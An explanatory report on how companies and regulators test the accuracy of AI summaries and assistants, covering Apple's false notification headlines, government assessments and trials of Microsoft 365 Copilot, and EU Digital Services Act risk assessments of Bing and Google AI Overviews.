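A broader safety test used more than a thousand adversarial prompts about harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality. Graders found that the on-device model broke Apple's policy in 7.5 percent of its replies, a lower rate than any of its rivals. Apple had removed prompts that consistently got harmless replies, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the test covered the model's replies to prompts, not its summaries of alerts, and Apple combined the factuality results with those for harmful content and sensitive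 topics.

Red teamers had a similar focus. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a basic exercise in which each tester received a category from Apple's list of harms, such as hate speech or graphic violence, and tried to make the model produce it. A tester looking for graphic violence might not notice that a summary misstated who shot whom. Apple also red-teamed individual features.

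In the same 2024 post, Apple acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". It didn't say how often.

### Gaps in the evaluation

The test set included stacks of several items merged into one summary, but Apple didn't report those results separately or say whether the items in a stack were related. Seven messages from one friend are usually part of the same conversation, while three alerts from a news app may be about unrelated stories. A model could do well on the first kind of stack and badly on the second without much effect on its average score.

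Merging also makes each summary more likely to contain an error. If the model gets 4 percent of single items wrong, and the errors are independent, about 11.5 percent of three-item summaries and 18.5 percent of five-item summaries will contain at least one error. The actual rates may be higher, because the model can also mix up items when it combines them.

Apple gave no separate score for news either. If only 75 of the 750 test notifications were news, the test would probably have missed an error that affects one news summary in a thousand. Google's raters were similarly unlikely to see the answers about rocks and glue.

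None of the five ratings covered whose name appeared on the summary. A grader who saw a false statement beside the original text would know that the model had made the mistake, but someone who saw it on a phone next to the BBC's logo would reasonably blame the BBC.

Apple could have run a better test with fairly little effort. News alerts are public, so it could have collected a few months of real ones, combined them as a phone would, and added a question asking graders whether the publisher would have to correct each summary.

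### The false headlines

The first widely reported error came on November 21, 2024, in a summary of three New York Times alerts. A journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative news site, posted a screenshot, which the BBC couldn't verify. Apple Intelligence launched in Britain a few weeks later, and that week the BBC complained to Apple about a false headline attributed to the BBC, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Apple declined to comment. Two more false statements appeared on January 3, 2025, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

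| Name on the alert | False line | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |
| BBC News | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had not shot himself |
| BBC News | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler had won the semi-final and would play the final that evening |
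| BBC Sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The story was apparently about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva |

In the BBC's three cases, the rest of the summary was accurate. The false line about Mangione, for example, appeared with two correct ones about Syria and South Korea. The correct lines probably made the false one more believable, since a reader who recognised those stories had some reason to trust the whole summary.

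Like the screenshots of AI Overviews, these examples can't provide an error rate. BBC News points out that most people's summaries are probably unique, since each phone combines different alerts. The BBC therefore couldn't see what its readers were seeing.

Apple couldn't easily measure how often its notification summaries were wrong. It says the phone itself generates them, in a system that works "without Apple collecting your personal data". This is good for privacy, but it means Apple can't simply grade a random sample of live output, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT. Users could report a bad summary, but Apple hasn't said how many did, and they usually had to read the original alert or already know the story to spot one.

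### How three alerts become one false sentence

Apple's notification summaries are so short that one missing word can make them false. Adding "semi-final" would have made the headline about Littler's darts match true, and "arrest warrant for Netanyahu" is only two words longer than "Netanyahu arrested".

The model also has very little to work from, since it rewrites the title and text of each alert (Lane, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*). A journalist shortening the darts alert would know that the final was still to come, but the model would have had that information only if it was in the alert.

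Combining unrelated alerts adds the risk of attaching one story's facts to another. Suppose that an invented newspaper, the Northvale Herald, sends three alerts on a Thursday morning:

1. "Rail chief questioned by councillors over depot fire"
2. "Man, 34, arrested after depot fire"
3. "Northvale trains to carry bikes free at all hours from Saturday"

The phone gathers them into one message and asks the model for a short line. The first two both mention the depot fire, so the model treats them as one story. "Rail chief" is more specific than "Man, 34", so it keeps the rail chief. It also keeps "arrested", which is shorter and more dramatic than "questioned by councillors". Finally, it cuts the date from the third alert. The phone displays:

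"Rail chief arrested over depot fire; trains carry bikes free at all hours."

The first half of the summary is false and possibly libellous, and the second half will be true on Saturday but could get a cyclist turned away on Thursday. Nearly every word comes from the alerts, so a check only for unfamiliar names or facts would miss both problems. "Rail chief questioned, man arrested over depot fire" would have been accurate and only two words longer.

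One of Apple's graders would probably have caught this by comparing the summary with the alerts. It would then have counted as one poor summary out of 750, just as a summary with bad grammar would.

Summaries can also be wrong when a story is still developing. TidBITS notes that the information may have changed several times since the first alert. If the Herald reported two people missing at nine o'clock and both safe at ten, a summary of the two alerts could contain both claims or only the outdated one.

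### Suspension and return

Apple didn't reply to the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines* reports that the update was due "in the coming weeks". Critics rightly found this inadequate, because labelling the false summary "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" as AI-written would not have corrected it. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had already asked Apple to drop news summaries.

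Then a Washington Post columnist reported another bad summary, of the Post's own alerts. On January 16, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. Most people would have to wait for the general release, which usually comes several weeks after testing begins, according to Associated Press' *Apple pulls error-prone AI-generated news summaries in its beta iPhone software* (2025). Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics, and it added a warning about errors to the settings, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

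Reporters Without Borders said the feature shouldn't return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No summarising model can meet that standard, and newspapers don't either. A more useful condition would have been a published error rate for news summaries, low enough for publishers to accept.

Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released them to everyone that autumn. Users can now turn summaries on separately for news and entertainment, social apps, and everything else. Only the news option carries a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* says the warning doesn't bode well for a feature that relies on accuracy. The warning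 also undermines the purpose of the summaries, since anyone who follows it has to read the original alerts.

Each news summary also got a footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which at least makes readers less likely to blame the publisher for errors. Apple said little about whether it had made the summaries more accurate. The reviewer in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* had seen about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18, across all apps, and couldn't recall any since news summaries returned. He also found no reports of new controversies, even though more people had phones that could run the feature. This is some evidence of improvement, but it mostly comes from one person's memory, and the press reports only a small share of errors.

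### Independent audits

The most detailed outside test is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) by AI Forensics, one of the groups that tested Bing Chat's election answers in 2023. It looked for social bias, but part of it measured how often the model adds claims that aren't in its source.

The researchers wrote more than 70,000 short scenarios in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people with different jobs. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people 77 percent of the time, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as taking "he" to mean the surgeon and "she" to mean the nurse. About half of all the summaries therefore contained an unsupported claim that matched a stereotype.

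In another 900 ambiguous scenarios about traits such as sexuality and disability, the model invented a connection 15 percent of the time. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and said that one had tested positive, without specifying which. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, invented connections in only 6 percent of these scenarios, so small models can avoid many of these errors.

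The group also tested what the summaries leave out. It wrote 200 news stories in four versions that differed in the main character's ethnicity, then had Apple's model summarise each version ten times. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53 percent of white characters, 64 percent of Black, 86 percent of Hispanic and 89 percent of Asian ones. Even if each summary is accurate, together they could mislead readers about who appears in the news.

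AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* stresses that the inputs were deliberately ambiguous. The 77 and 15 percent figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary messages. The researchers also tested the model through Apple's developer tools rather than in live notifications. Apple's own summaries use a special adapter, which may make them better or worse than those tested. Still, Apple's suspension applied only to news and entertainment apps. If live summaries make the same mistakes, the errors could also affect messages from a doctor or an employer, which journalists are unlikely to see.

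*AI-Generated Email Summaries*, a study by the marketing firm BuzzStream, examined 628 email summaries from Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail and found that they misrepresented data about a third of the time. Apple's graders had rated only 7.2 percent of the company's email summaries poor. The two results may not conflict, because BuzzStream's figure combines three companies' products and covers only the misrepresentation of data.

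### Apple's current position

Apple has since replaced the model twice. Apple (2025) illustrated how it tests individual features with the example of turning a photo of an event flyer into a calendar entry. In June 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of models, which it built with Google. Graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old model's on 23.3 percent. The ratings covered truthfulness, presentation and following instructions, so they don't show how much more accurate the new model is. For individual features, Apple reported results for synthetic voices and dictation, but not for notification summaries.

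The new models reached the public in September 2026 with iOS 27. Lane, whose company sells software for sending notifications, wrote in July 2026 that Apple had never claimed to have fixed the accuracy of its summaries, and that reviewers still considered notifications the weakest part of the improved system. She advised companies to put the main point first, write literally and make sure each alert makes sense on its own. The BBC could also follow this advice, but its alert "Littler wins semi-final" was already clear enough before the model shortened it.

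## Microsoft 365 Copilot in government offices

An organisation can test office software on its own letters, spreadsheets and minutes before giving it to staff, which outside researchers can't do. Several governments have assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. European governments mostly used privacy reviews, which treat false answers as one risk among several.

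### What Copilot reads

Copilot uses Microsoft Graph to find text for the model in the organisation's emails, chats, files, calendars and meetings. In an example from PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025), a user asks for the action items from their last meeting, and Copilot retrieves the notes from Teams and uses them to write its answer. Copilot can also search the web through Bing if the organisation allows it.

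Microsoft limits Copilot to material the user has permission to open, so two colleagues can get different answers to the same question. Suppose Northvale's council keeps its signed agreement with the railway in a folder that only the lawyers can open, and an old draft in a shared folder. The draft lets bikes travel free at all hours, but the signed version excludes the morning rush. A lawyer who asks Copilot when bikes travel free may get the right answer, but a transport officer will probably get the wrong one, with a link to the draft, even if Copilot summarises the draft accurately.

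Old files are a problem for software like Copilot. The IBD, which advises Dutch municipalities on information security, warns that many municipalities store outdated information. Microsoft offers tools for labelling documents and controlling access to them, but the IBD says most municipalities don't use these tools because they take so much time to set up.

### What Microsoft tests

Microsoft tested Copilot much as it had tested the new Bing. In a document it retired in February 2026, Microsoft described red teaming Copilot before release, then using a model to label simulated conversations.

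The current description of Copilot's testing adds that the test sets include factual questions, summaries, questions that require several documents, and typical business tasks. Microsoft uses a model to assess whether each answer is grounded and its citations are relevant. It runs the tests with Copilot's safety features on, which is sensible because customers get the product that way.

However, Microsoft gives no scores. It says it broadly defines good performance as the application performing "as users expect", because two people may disagree about how useful an answer is. But they should still be able to agree on facts, such as whether a committee approved a budget.

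Microsoft publishes the grading tools it offers to software developers, but it doesn't say whether it tests Copilot with the same settings. The grader's instructions, in the code file *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, define groundedness as "how faithfully a response adheres to the information provided" in the source text.

The grader is again a language model that scores answers from 1 to 5, according to Microsoft's *Built in evaluators*. That document also lists a newer tool that returns only pass or fail. In Microsoft's *RAG evaluators*, 1 means very poor, 5 means excellent, and the default pass mark is 3. The grader also writes a sentence explaining its score.

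Suppose the minutes of a meeting include this sentence: "The committee discussed buying 12 buses and deferred the decision to June." Below are three possible summaries, with an assessment of each.

| Summary | Compared with the minutes | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee put off a decision on 12 buses until June." | Same meaning | 5 |
| "The committee put off a decision on 12 buses until June because of the cost." | Adds a reason | Perhaps 3 or 4 |
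| "The committee approved 12 buses." | Contradicts them | 1 or 2 |

The summary with the invented reason could pass. A system can therefore have a high pass rate even if many of its answers contain a made-up detail, and a buyer who sees only the pass rate can't tell how many do. Raising the pass mark to 5 would help, but the grader would then also fail some answers for harmless differences.

The grader also can't account for documents that Copilot didn't retrieve. The transport officer's answer about bikes would score 5 because it matches the draft.

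Automatic correction has the same weakness. *Why AI sometimes gets it wrong* (Ho, June 2024) reported that Microsoft was developing a feature for its business customers that would detect unsupported claims and rewrite them to fit the source data. Even if the model had got the rush-hour rule right, a tool like this could rewrite it to match the old draft.

### The Dutch assessments

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation describes what data it will use and why, rates the risks to the people concerned, and decides how to prevent them. It must consult the privacy regulator before it starts if a high risk remains, but not if the remaining risk is medium.

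The assessment covers false answers only when they involve personal data, which the GDPR requires to be accurate. It covers the error if Copilot wrongly writes that a civil servant was once suspended, but not if Copilot gives the wrong cost for a bridge, even though that mistake might do more damage.

Microsoft can't assess Copilot's risks on its customers' behalf, because the risks depend on how each customer uses it. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template to which public bodies must add their own risks and safeguards. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO (2024), drafted a 169-page assessment of Copilot for its own use. Økonomistyrelsen, a Danish government agency, wrote the 245-page *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) and produced a second version less than three months after the first.

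In the Netherlands, two bodies divided the work of assessing Copilot. SLM Rijk, a government team that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had the consultancy Privacy Company assess the version for large organisations. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, assessed the education version with outside privacy experts and published a 213-page report, according to Computable. Both assessments came out in December 2024, and each found four high risks.

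Much of the testing examined what Copilot sends to Microsoft. For the later update of SURF's assessment, Privacy Company used Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in web browsers, and intercepted the network traffic. PPC Land reports that the company found 208 types of telemetry event, which are technical reports about how people use the software.

The assessors also tested Copilot's answers. In one test, they put ten articles in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, and asked about international data transfers. Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but its citations for all five linked to the same one of the ten articles. Anyone who checked only that each link worked would have found a real article every time. The assessors also documented cases where Copilot cited papers that didn't exist or attributed claims to the wrong source.

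Like a red team's results, these examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The assessors' published summaries contain no error rate, so a rating of "high" is a judgment about how likely and how serious the harm would be, and another competent assessor could have judged differently.

Three of the four high risks came from Microsoft's handling of data about Copilot's use. The fourth was that Copilot could generate false or incomplete personal data and harm the people it described. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) gives the example of a question about a professor or a politician.

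The assessors rated this risk as high because of both the errors themselves and how people would use the answers. According to the IBD's summary, Microsoft puts a warning under every answer, but the chance that users would miss wrong personal data was still too great. The chat format encourages misplaced trust, and the assessors thought Microsoft added too little "friction", meaning anything that makes people pause and remember that the software predicts words. Microsoft had said that Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable, but it didn't show customers its measurements.

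That last complaint is probably the most important. Customers had the files and knew how they would use Copilot's answers, but Microsoft had tested it on far more questions than any customer could. Customers had to rate the risk without seeing those test results, which were the only large set of measurements of it.

### The advice not to use it

In *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), the government team SLM Rijk told its members that they could not yet use Copilot legally. It had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested remedies, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. Existing pilots could continue if they stayed manageable, for instance with enough supervision and no uses aimed at processing personal data. SURF also advised its members against using Copilot for now, and Amsterdam decided not to start a planned pilot.

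The IBD thought the advice was too broad and limited it to personal data, pointing out that a municipality could safely use Copilot to write a short text about an event for residents. That's reasonable from a privacy standpoint, but Copilot could still get the date wrong.

SLM Rijk also tried to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped before finishing because the method didn't suit a general-purpose system. An assessor can list the people affected by a program that selects tax returns for inspection. This is harder for Copilot, which might summarise a tax complaint or draft a speech.

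### From high risk to medium

Microsoft responded with a letter, which Belghmidi published as *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. On most issues, Microsoft promised specific measures by April 4, 2025, such as keeping diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, with some exceptions. On accuracy, it promised to discuss an industry-wide standard, provide "insights" into its privacy principle and investigate ways for customers to evaluate accuracy themselves. These commitments did not require Microsoft to make Copilot more accurate or publish an error rate.

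Before the deadline, Microsoft said it had addressed all four concerns. In *Microsoft Update*, De Ranitz cites the company's new ISO 42001 certificate as evidence of its investment in accuracy. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so the certificate doesn't show how often Copilot is wrong. De Ranitz also writes that Microsoft and its customers share responsibility for inaccurate output, and that customers must teach their staff that Copilot predicts text.

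SURF published its updated assessment in September 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports that Microsoft had "taken or announced" measures against all four high risks. Two of the risks fell to low, but those from false personal data and the long storage of data about users fell only to medium.

| Date | Risk from false personal data | Advice |
|---|---|---|
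| December 2024 | High | Don't use Copilot yet; small government pilots may continue |
| September 2025 | Medium | Education institutions may consider limited use, with precautions |
| May 2026 | Medium | Unchanged |

The lower rating isn't good evidence that Copilot had become more accurate. It rested partly on user interface changes that Microsoft had announced but not yet made. These were supposed to add the missing friction, but the details were confidential, so customers couldn't judge whether they would work. Privacy Company also wrote that it couldn't yet verify some of Microsoft's measures, and that the two medium ratings could return to high if Microsoft did too little.

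Copilot's filters were another reason the rating didn't fall to low. Microsoft had added a "Workplace Harms" filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their messages at work. PPC Land reports that Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose. Customers couldn't adjust it or switch it off. Such a filter may prevent unfair claims about people, but it can also make answers incomplete. If a manager asks for a summary of a complaint about an employee and the filter removes the main allegation, the manager may not know that anything is missing.

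Privacy Company gave institutions a long list of precautions, which included that they had to set clear rules on using AI, decide which tasks were suitable, and "seriously monitor the quality of work generated with Copilot". SURF also asked for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. Collecting the complaints in one place is a good idea, because an error that seems isolated at one university may turn out to be common.

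One of the precautions may increase errors. For privacy reasons, Privacy Company recommended blocking Copilot's access to Bing. The IBD tells administrators how to do this but warns that Copilot will then give less accurate answers based on older information. Microsoft recommends leaving web access on for better accuracy. A university could reasonably choose either setting, but it should test Copilot with the one it intends to use.

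SURF had planned to reassess Copilot after half a year. On May 27, 2026, Microsoft announced in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) that SLM Rijk and SURF had not changed their advice and that responsible use remained possible. The announcement also acknowledges that the assessors still considered accuracy a medium risk. Microsoft had said more than a year earlier that it had dealt with the problem.

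The University of Twente planned to give Copilot to 250 employees from the end of September 2026 (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). Its information security chief, Henk Swaters, said many people were already using AI and it was better to provide it safely than to hold it back. That's a fair argument, since staff who can't use Copilot may paste documents into a chatbot that nobody has assessed. The university hopes to learn by the end of the year how staff use Copilot and what they have found.

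### Trials in Australia and Britain

The Australian and British governments gave Copilot to thousands of staff and asked them what they thought.

| Trial | Period | Staff with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government | January–June 2024 | About 7,600 in more than 60 agencies |
| UK government | October–December 2024 | 20,000 in 12 organisations |
| UK Department for Business and Trade | October–December 2024 | 1,000 |

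Australia's Digital Transformation Agency studied Copilot through surveys, interviews and focus groups. Many participants said that Copilot sped up and improved their work, but they also said its answers were unpredictable, and checking and editing them used up some of the time saved. In one of the surveys, most managers said they couldn't recognise work their staff had produced with Copilot, so they were unlikely to know when to check for the sort of mistakes it makes.

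The main finding of the large British trial was that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate. This figure does not measure accuracy, since someone who accepts a false summary without checking it saves more time than someone who checks it and finds the error.

The Department for Business and Trade asked about errors more directly. About a fifth of respondents said they had noticed hallucinations, and about twice as many said they hadn't. The department also watched a small number of staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot were faster and more accurate at summarising reports and writing emails, but slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The tasks are better evidence about accuracy than the survey because someone other than the user checked the work, but too few staff took part to give a reliable error rate.

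### Why self-reported errors undercount

If a fifth of users noticed at least one error during the trial, that result is compatible with very different error rates, depending on how much people used Copilot. If each person read 100 answers, one noticed error per 450 answers would be enough to produce it. If each person read only 20, it would take one per 90.

Users also miss errors, often because they asked for a summary of a document they hadn't read or a meeting they hadn't attended, so they have nothing to compare it with. If they notice a quarter of the errors, the true rate is four times the reported one. They may also forget an error before the survey arrives, or fix it and think of it as normal editing. Some users will report a correct but surprising answer as false, but this is probably less common because people tend to look up things that surprise them.

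Errors that users notice are the least dangerous, because users can correct them. In a survey, users mostly report these errors, not the unnoticed ones that end up in a letter or a decision.

A buyer can do better with a small test. Staff could write 200 questions about the organisation's own files, agree on the answers beforehand, and run the questions from accounts with different permissions. Some questions should be about documents that exist in several versions, and others about things that aren't in the files. If Copilot got all 200 right, the true error rate on similar questions would probably be below 1.5 percent. If it got 20 wrong, the organisation would know which tasks to forbid. The test might take a few people a week or two, which is much less work than a 200-page privacy assessment.

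### The match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had advised that the match was high risk. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

When MPs asked about the error, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force didn't use AI and that the false match had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to them to correct this, saying it had come from Microsoft Copilot. He retired that month, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, so the invented match wasn't the only basis for the ban. But it had appeared in an official report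 to a committee deciding whether people could attend a public event.

Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name, and Guildford's correction didn't establish that this was the office version assessed in the Netherlands. Either version could make this kind of mistake if it searched the web.

A privacy assessment like the Dutch ones would probably have missed the problem, because a football match isn't personal data. Its precautions might still have helped, since the IBD's list includes checking every answer and logging how staff use AI. A staff survey would have been useless, because whoever copied the match into the report evidently believed it.

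Microsoft's groundedness check might have flagged the answer, but only if no page that Copilot retrieved mentioned such a match. A good average score in Microsoft's pre-release tests wouldn't have ruled out this error, because even a very accurate system will occasionally invent a match.

The force's best chance of catching the weakness before rollout was to test Copilot on the task itself. It could have asked Copilot about previous matches involving 50 visiting clubs and compared the answers with published results. The list should have included clubs that had played in Britain only once or twice, or never, since a model asked about previous matches may invent one. Such a test could still have missed this particular error, but it would have given the force some idea of how often to expect errors of this kind.

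Once Copilot was in use, anyone could have caught the error by looking up West Ham's past results, which takes a minute or two. The report could also have cited a source for each match and marked AI-generated passages so that readers knew what to check. The chief constable might then have known where the match came from before he answered MPs' questions.

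## The European duty to assess risk before release

No law required most of the tests described so far. The main exception is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest search engines to assess certain risks every year and before they release any feature that could greatly affect those risks.

### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. It designated Google Search and Bing as qualifying in April 2023.

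Under Article 34, the companies that run these services must look for "systemic" risks, which are roughly risks to society as a whole. The article lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, media freedom and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

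False answers aren't a risk category of their own. A wrong voting deadline is a risk to elections, and a wrong drug dose is a risk to public health. But many of the mundane errors that outsiders have found in AI Overviews, such as the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum, probably don't fit any category.

A company must assess these risks at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on them. It must consider how severe and probable each risk is, whether people could manipulate the service, and how the risks differ between countries and languages. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as redesigning a feature, testing its algorithms or giving users more information. An outside auditor checks compliance every year.

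However, a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a feature, and it doesn't have to measure an error rate. The DSA also doesn't define "critical impact".

The public sees the assessments late because companies can wait for the audit before they publish. Microsoft (2023) submitted Bing's first assessment in August 2023. The first batch of public reports came out 15 months later, in late November 2024, according to Albert's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). Bing had changed many times by then. Albert notes that the reports immediately raised questions about what companies had blacked out.

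### The Commission's demands to Bing

The Commission considered the 2023 test of Bing Chat's election answers highly relevant to the DSA, according to AlgorithmWatch, which helped run the test. On March 14, 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six platforms what they were doing about the risks of generative AI. They had until April 5 to answer the questions about elections and April 26 to answer the rest, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

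On May 17 the European Commission sent Microsoft a legally binding demand for internal documents and data that the company hadn't disclosed in its first reply. According to *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the Commission suspected that Bing had breached the DSA over the risks of false answers, the viral spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The features in question were the chatbot Copilot in Bing and an image generator.

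Microsoft had until May 27 to answer, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament elections. The Commission could fine it up to 1 percent of its annual income or worldwide turnover for missing the deadline or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could also add periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its previous financial year was about $212 billion, so a 1 percent fine would have been more than $2 billion. The maximum fine for breaking the assessment duty is 6 percent.

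A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company had been "fully cooperating" with the first request, which was voluntary. That may be true, but a company can cooperate with a voluntary request and still withhold its test results.

The Commission said that after reading the replies it would decide on next steps, which could include formal proceedings. It doesn't seem to have opened any against Bing. Such replies aren't normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's documents settled the Commission's doubts or the Commission moved on to other cases.

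On October 1, 2024, Microsoft separated its Copilot chatbot from Bing, the service the Commission had been asking about, and launched it as its own consumer service, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft may have had purely commercial reasons for the split. It now reports on both this Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot as services that the Commission hasn't designated, so it has no duty to assess the systemic risks of either. That leaves customers of the office software with their own checks, such as the Dutch data protection assessments.

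### The election guidelines

Between its two demands to Bing, the Commission published guidelines for large platforms and search engines on protecting elections. These come closer than the DSA itself to requiring a test of accuracy. The Commission recommends that companies red-team generative AI features before release with a focus on elections, base election answers on official sources where possible, and warn users about errors. It also recommends that they set metrics for the factual accuracy of election answers and keep monitoring the results.

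A company that followed this advice would know the error rate of its election answers before voters saw them. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignores them has to show that its own measures work equally well. This gives companies a fairly strong incentive to follow the guidelines, but it only helps the Commission, because the guidelines don't require companies to publish their results.

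### What Bing's auditors checked

Microsoft hired the accounting firm Deloitte for Bing's first DSA audit and published a version without confidential material (Microsoft, 2024). The audit covers August 25, 2023, to May 31, 2024, a period that includes both of the Commission's demands.

Deloitte's overall conclusion was "Negative" because Bing failed 3 of 35 duties. Bing met 27, and Deloitte couldn't reach an opinion on the other 5. One of these was Bing's count of its monthly users, for which Microsoft hadn't kept complete records.

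On risk assessment and mitigation, however, Deloitte's conclusion was "Positive with Comments", meaning the auditors found that Bing had met these duties "in all material respects" in the same period in which the Commission suspected that it hadn't. Both could be right, because the auditors mainly checked that Microsoft had carried out an assessment properly. They read it, made sure it covered every category in the law, looked for the necessary approvals and recalculated the risk rankings. They also inspected Microsoft's procedures for assessing new features before release. None of the steps they list for these duties involved asking Bing a question and checking the answer. They also say they give no opinion on how Bing's algorithms work.

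Recalculating a ranking can confirm the arithmetic but not the scores behind it. Suppose a company scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It gives wrong voting dates a severity of 4 and, without safeguards, a probability of 3, which makes 12. It then decides that its safeguards reduce the probability to 1, so the remaining risk is 4, or "low". An auditor can confirm that 4 times 1 is 4, but someone has to test real answers to find out whether the probability should be 1. Deloitte inspected evidence of management's assumptions but doesn't describe it.

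Deloitte noted that Microsoft had no formal list matching each risk to a measurable safeguard, and no formal system of metrics to track whether the safeguards worked. It recommended that Microsoft create both by early 2025. Without such metrics, it's hard to see how anyone could establish that Bing's measures were "effective", as Article 35 requires.

Microsoft also supplied the definitions for the audit. It defined "critical impact" as "of significant or particularly great impact or effect", which leaves the company to decide when it needs a new assessment. A new chatbot would surely qualify, but a new model inside an existing feature might not. Yet Oumi's tests before and after an upgrade of AI Overviews suggest that a change of model can matter a great deal. Microsoft told Deloitte that it hoped the EU would clarify some of the requirements.

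### What Google published about AI Overviews

The Commission told the news service MLex that Google carried out a special assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU (*Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*). Google therefore seems to have accepted that the feature could have a critical impact. A later MLex article, *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*, describes the Commission's review as ongoing. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced a result.

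In December 2025, Google published a broader document, its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025*, which covers five of its services for the year to the end of June. Google writes that it had to develop its own method because there was no regulatory guidance. It drew up 42 statements of possible harm and applied 39 of them to Search. For each one, it used severity and probability to estimate the inherent risk, meaning the risk if Google did nothing. It then reviewed its safeguards and estimated the residual risk.

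Google devotes about a page to AI Overviews. It describes much the same pre-launch tests as it did in 2024 and concludes that grounding makes hallucinations "very rare", but gives no rate, sample size or definition. Xu and colleagues found that 11 percent of claims were unsupported. Even if that figure is somewhat too high, "very rare" seems optimistic.

Google does publish other measurements in the same report. It says that its filters for violent, profane and similar content in the Discover news feed are right 73 to 90 percent of the time when they block something, and that changes to Search cut people's exposure to explicit images in certain results by over 70 percent. Since Google publishes numbers for some risks, including unfavorable ones, the missing figure for AI Overviews looks more like a choice than a limit of the process.

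The filters that Google describes for AI Overviews screen for queries seeking hate speech, sexual or violent content, or information about private individuals. An ordinary question about medication would pass all of them, even if the answer gave the wrong dose. Google also acknowledges that the way it presents Search features may make them seem more credible than ordinary links. An error in an overview could therefore do more harm than the same error on a linked page.

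The stakes are also higher for Google than they were for Bing. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) puts Google's share of the search market at about 90 percent and Bing's at about 4 percent. It cites a market analysis in which about 60 percent of informational queries on Google produced an overview.

In September 2025 a group of German media and civil society organisations filed a DSA complaint about AI Overviews with Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In December the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for its AI answers. That investigation concerns competition, so it could end in a large fine without anyone checking whether the answers are true.

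### Bing's "low" risk

Microsoft (2026) reports that Bing's second and third assessments both gave a "Low" rating to the remaining risks most relevant to misinformation, which are those to elections and civic discourse, public health, and public security. Bing now shows AI summaries above some results and offers Copilot Search, which presents the whole results page as an AI answer.

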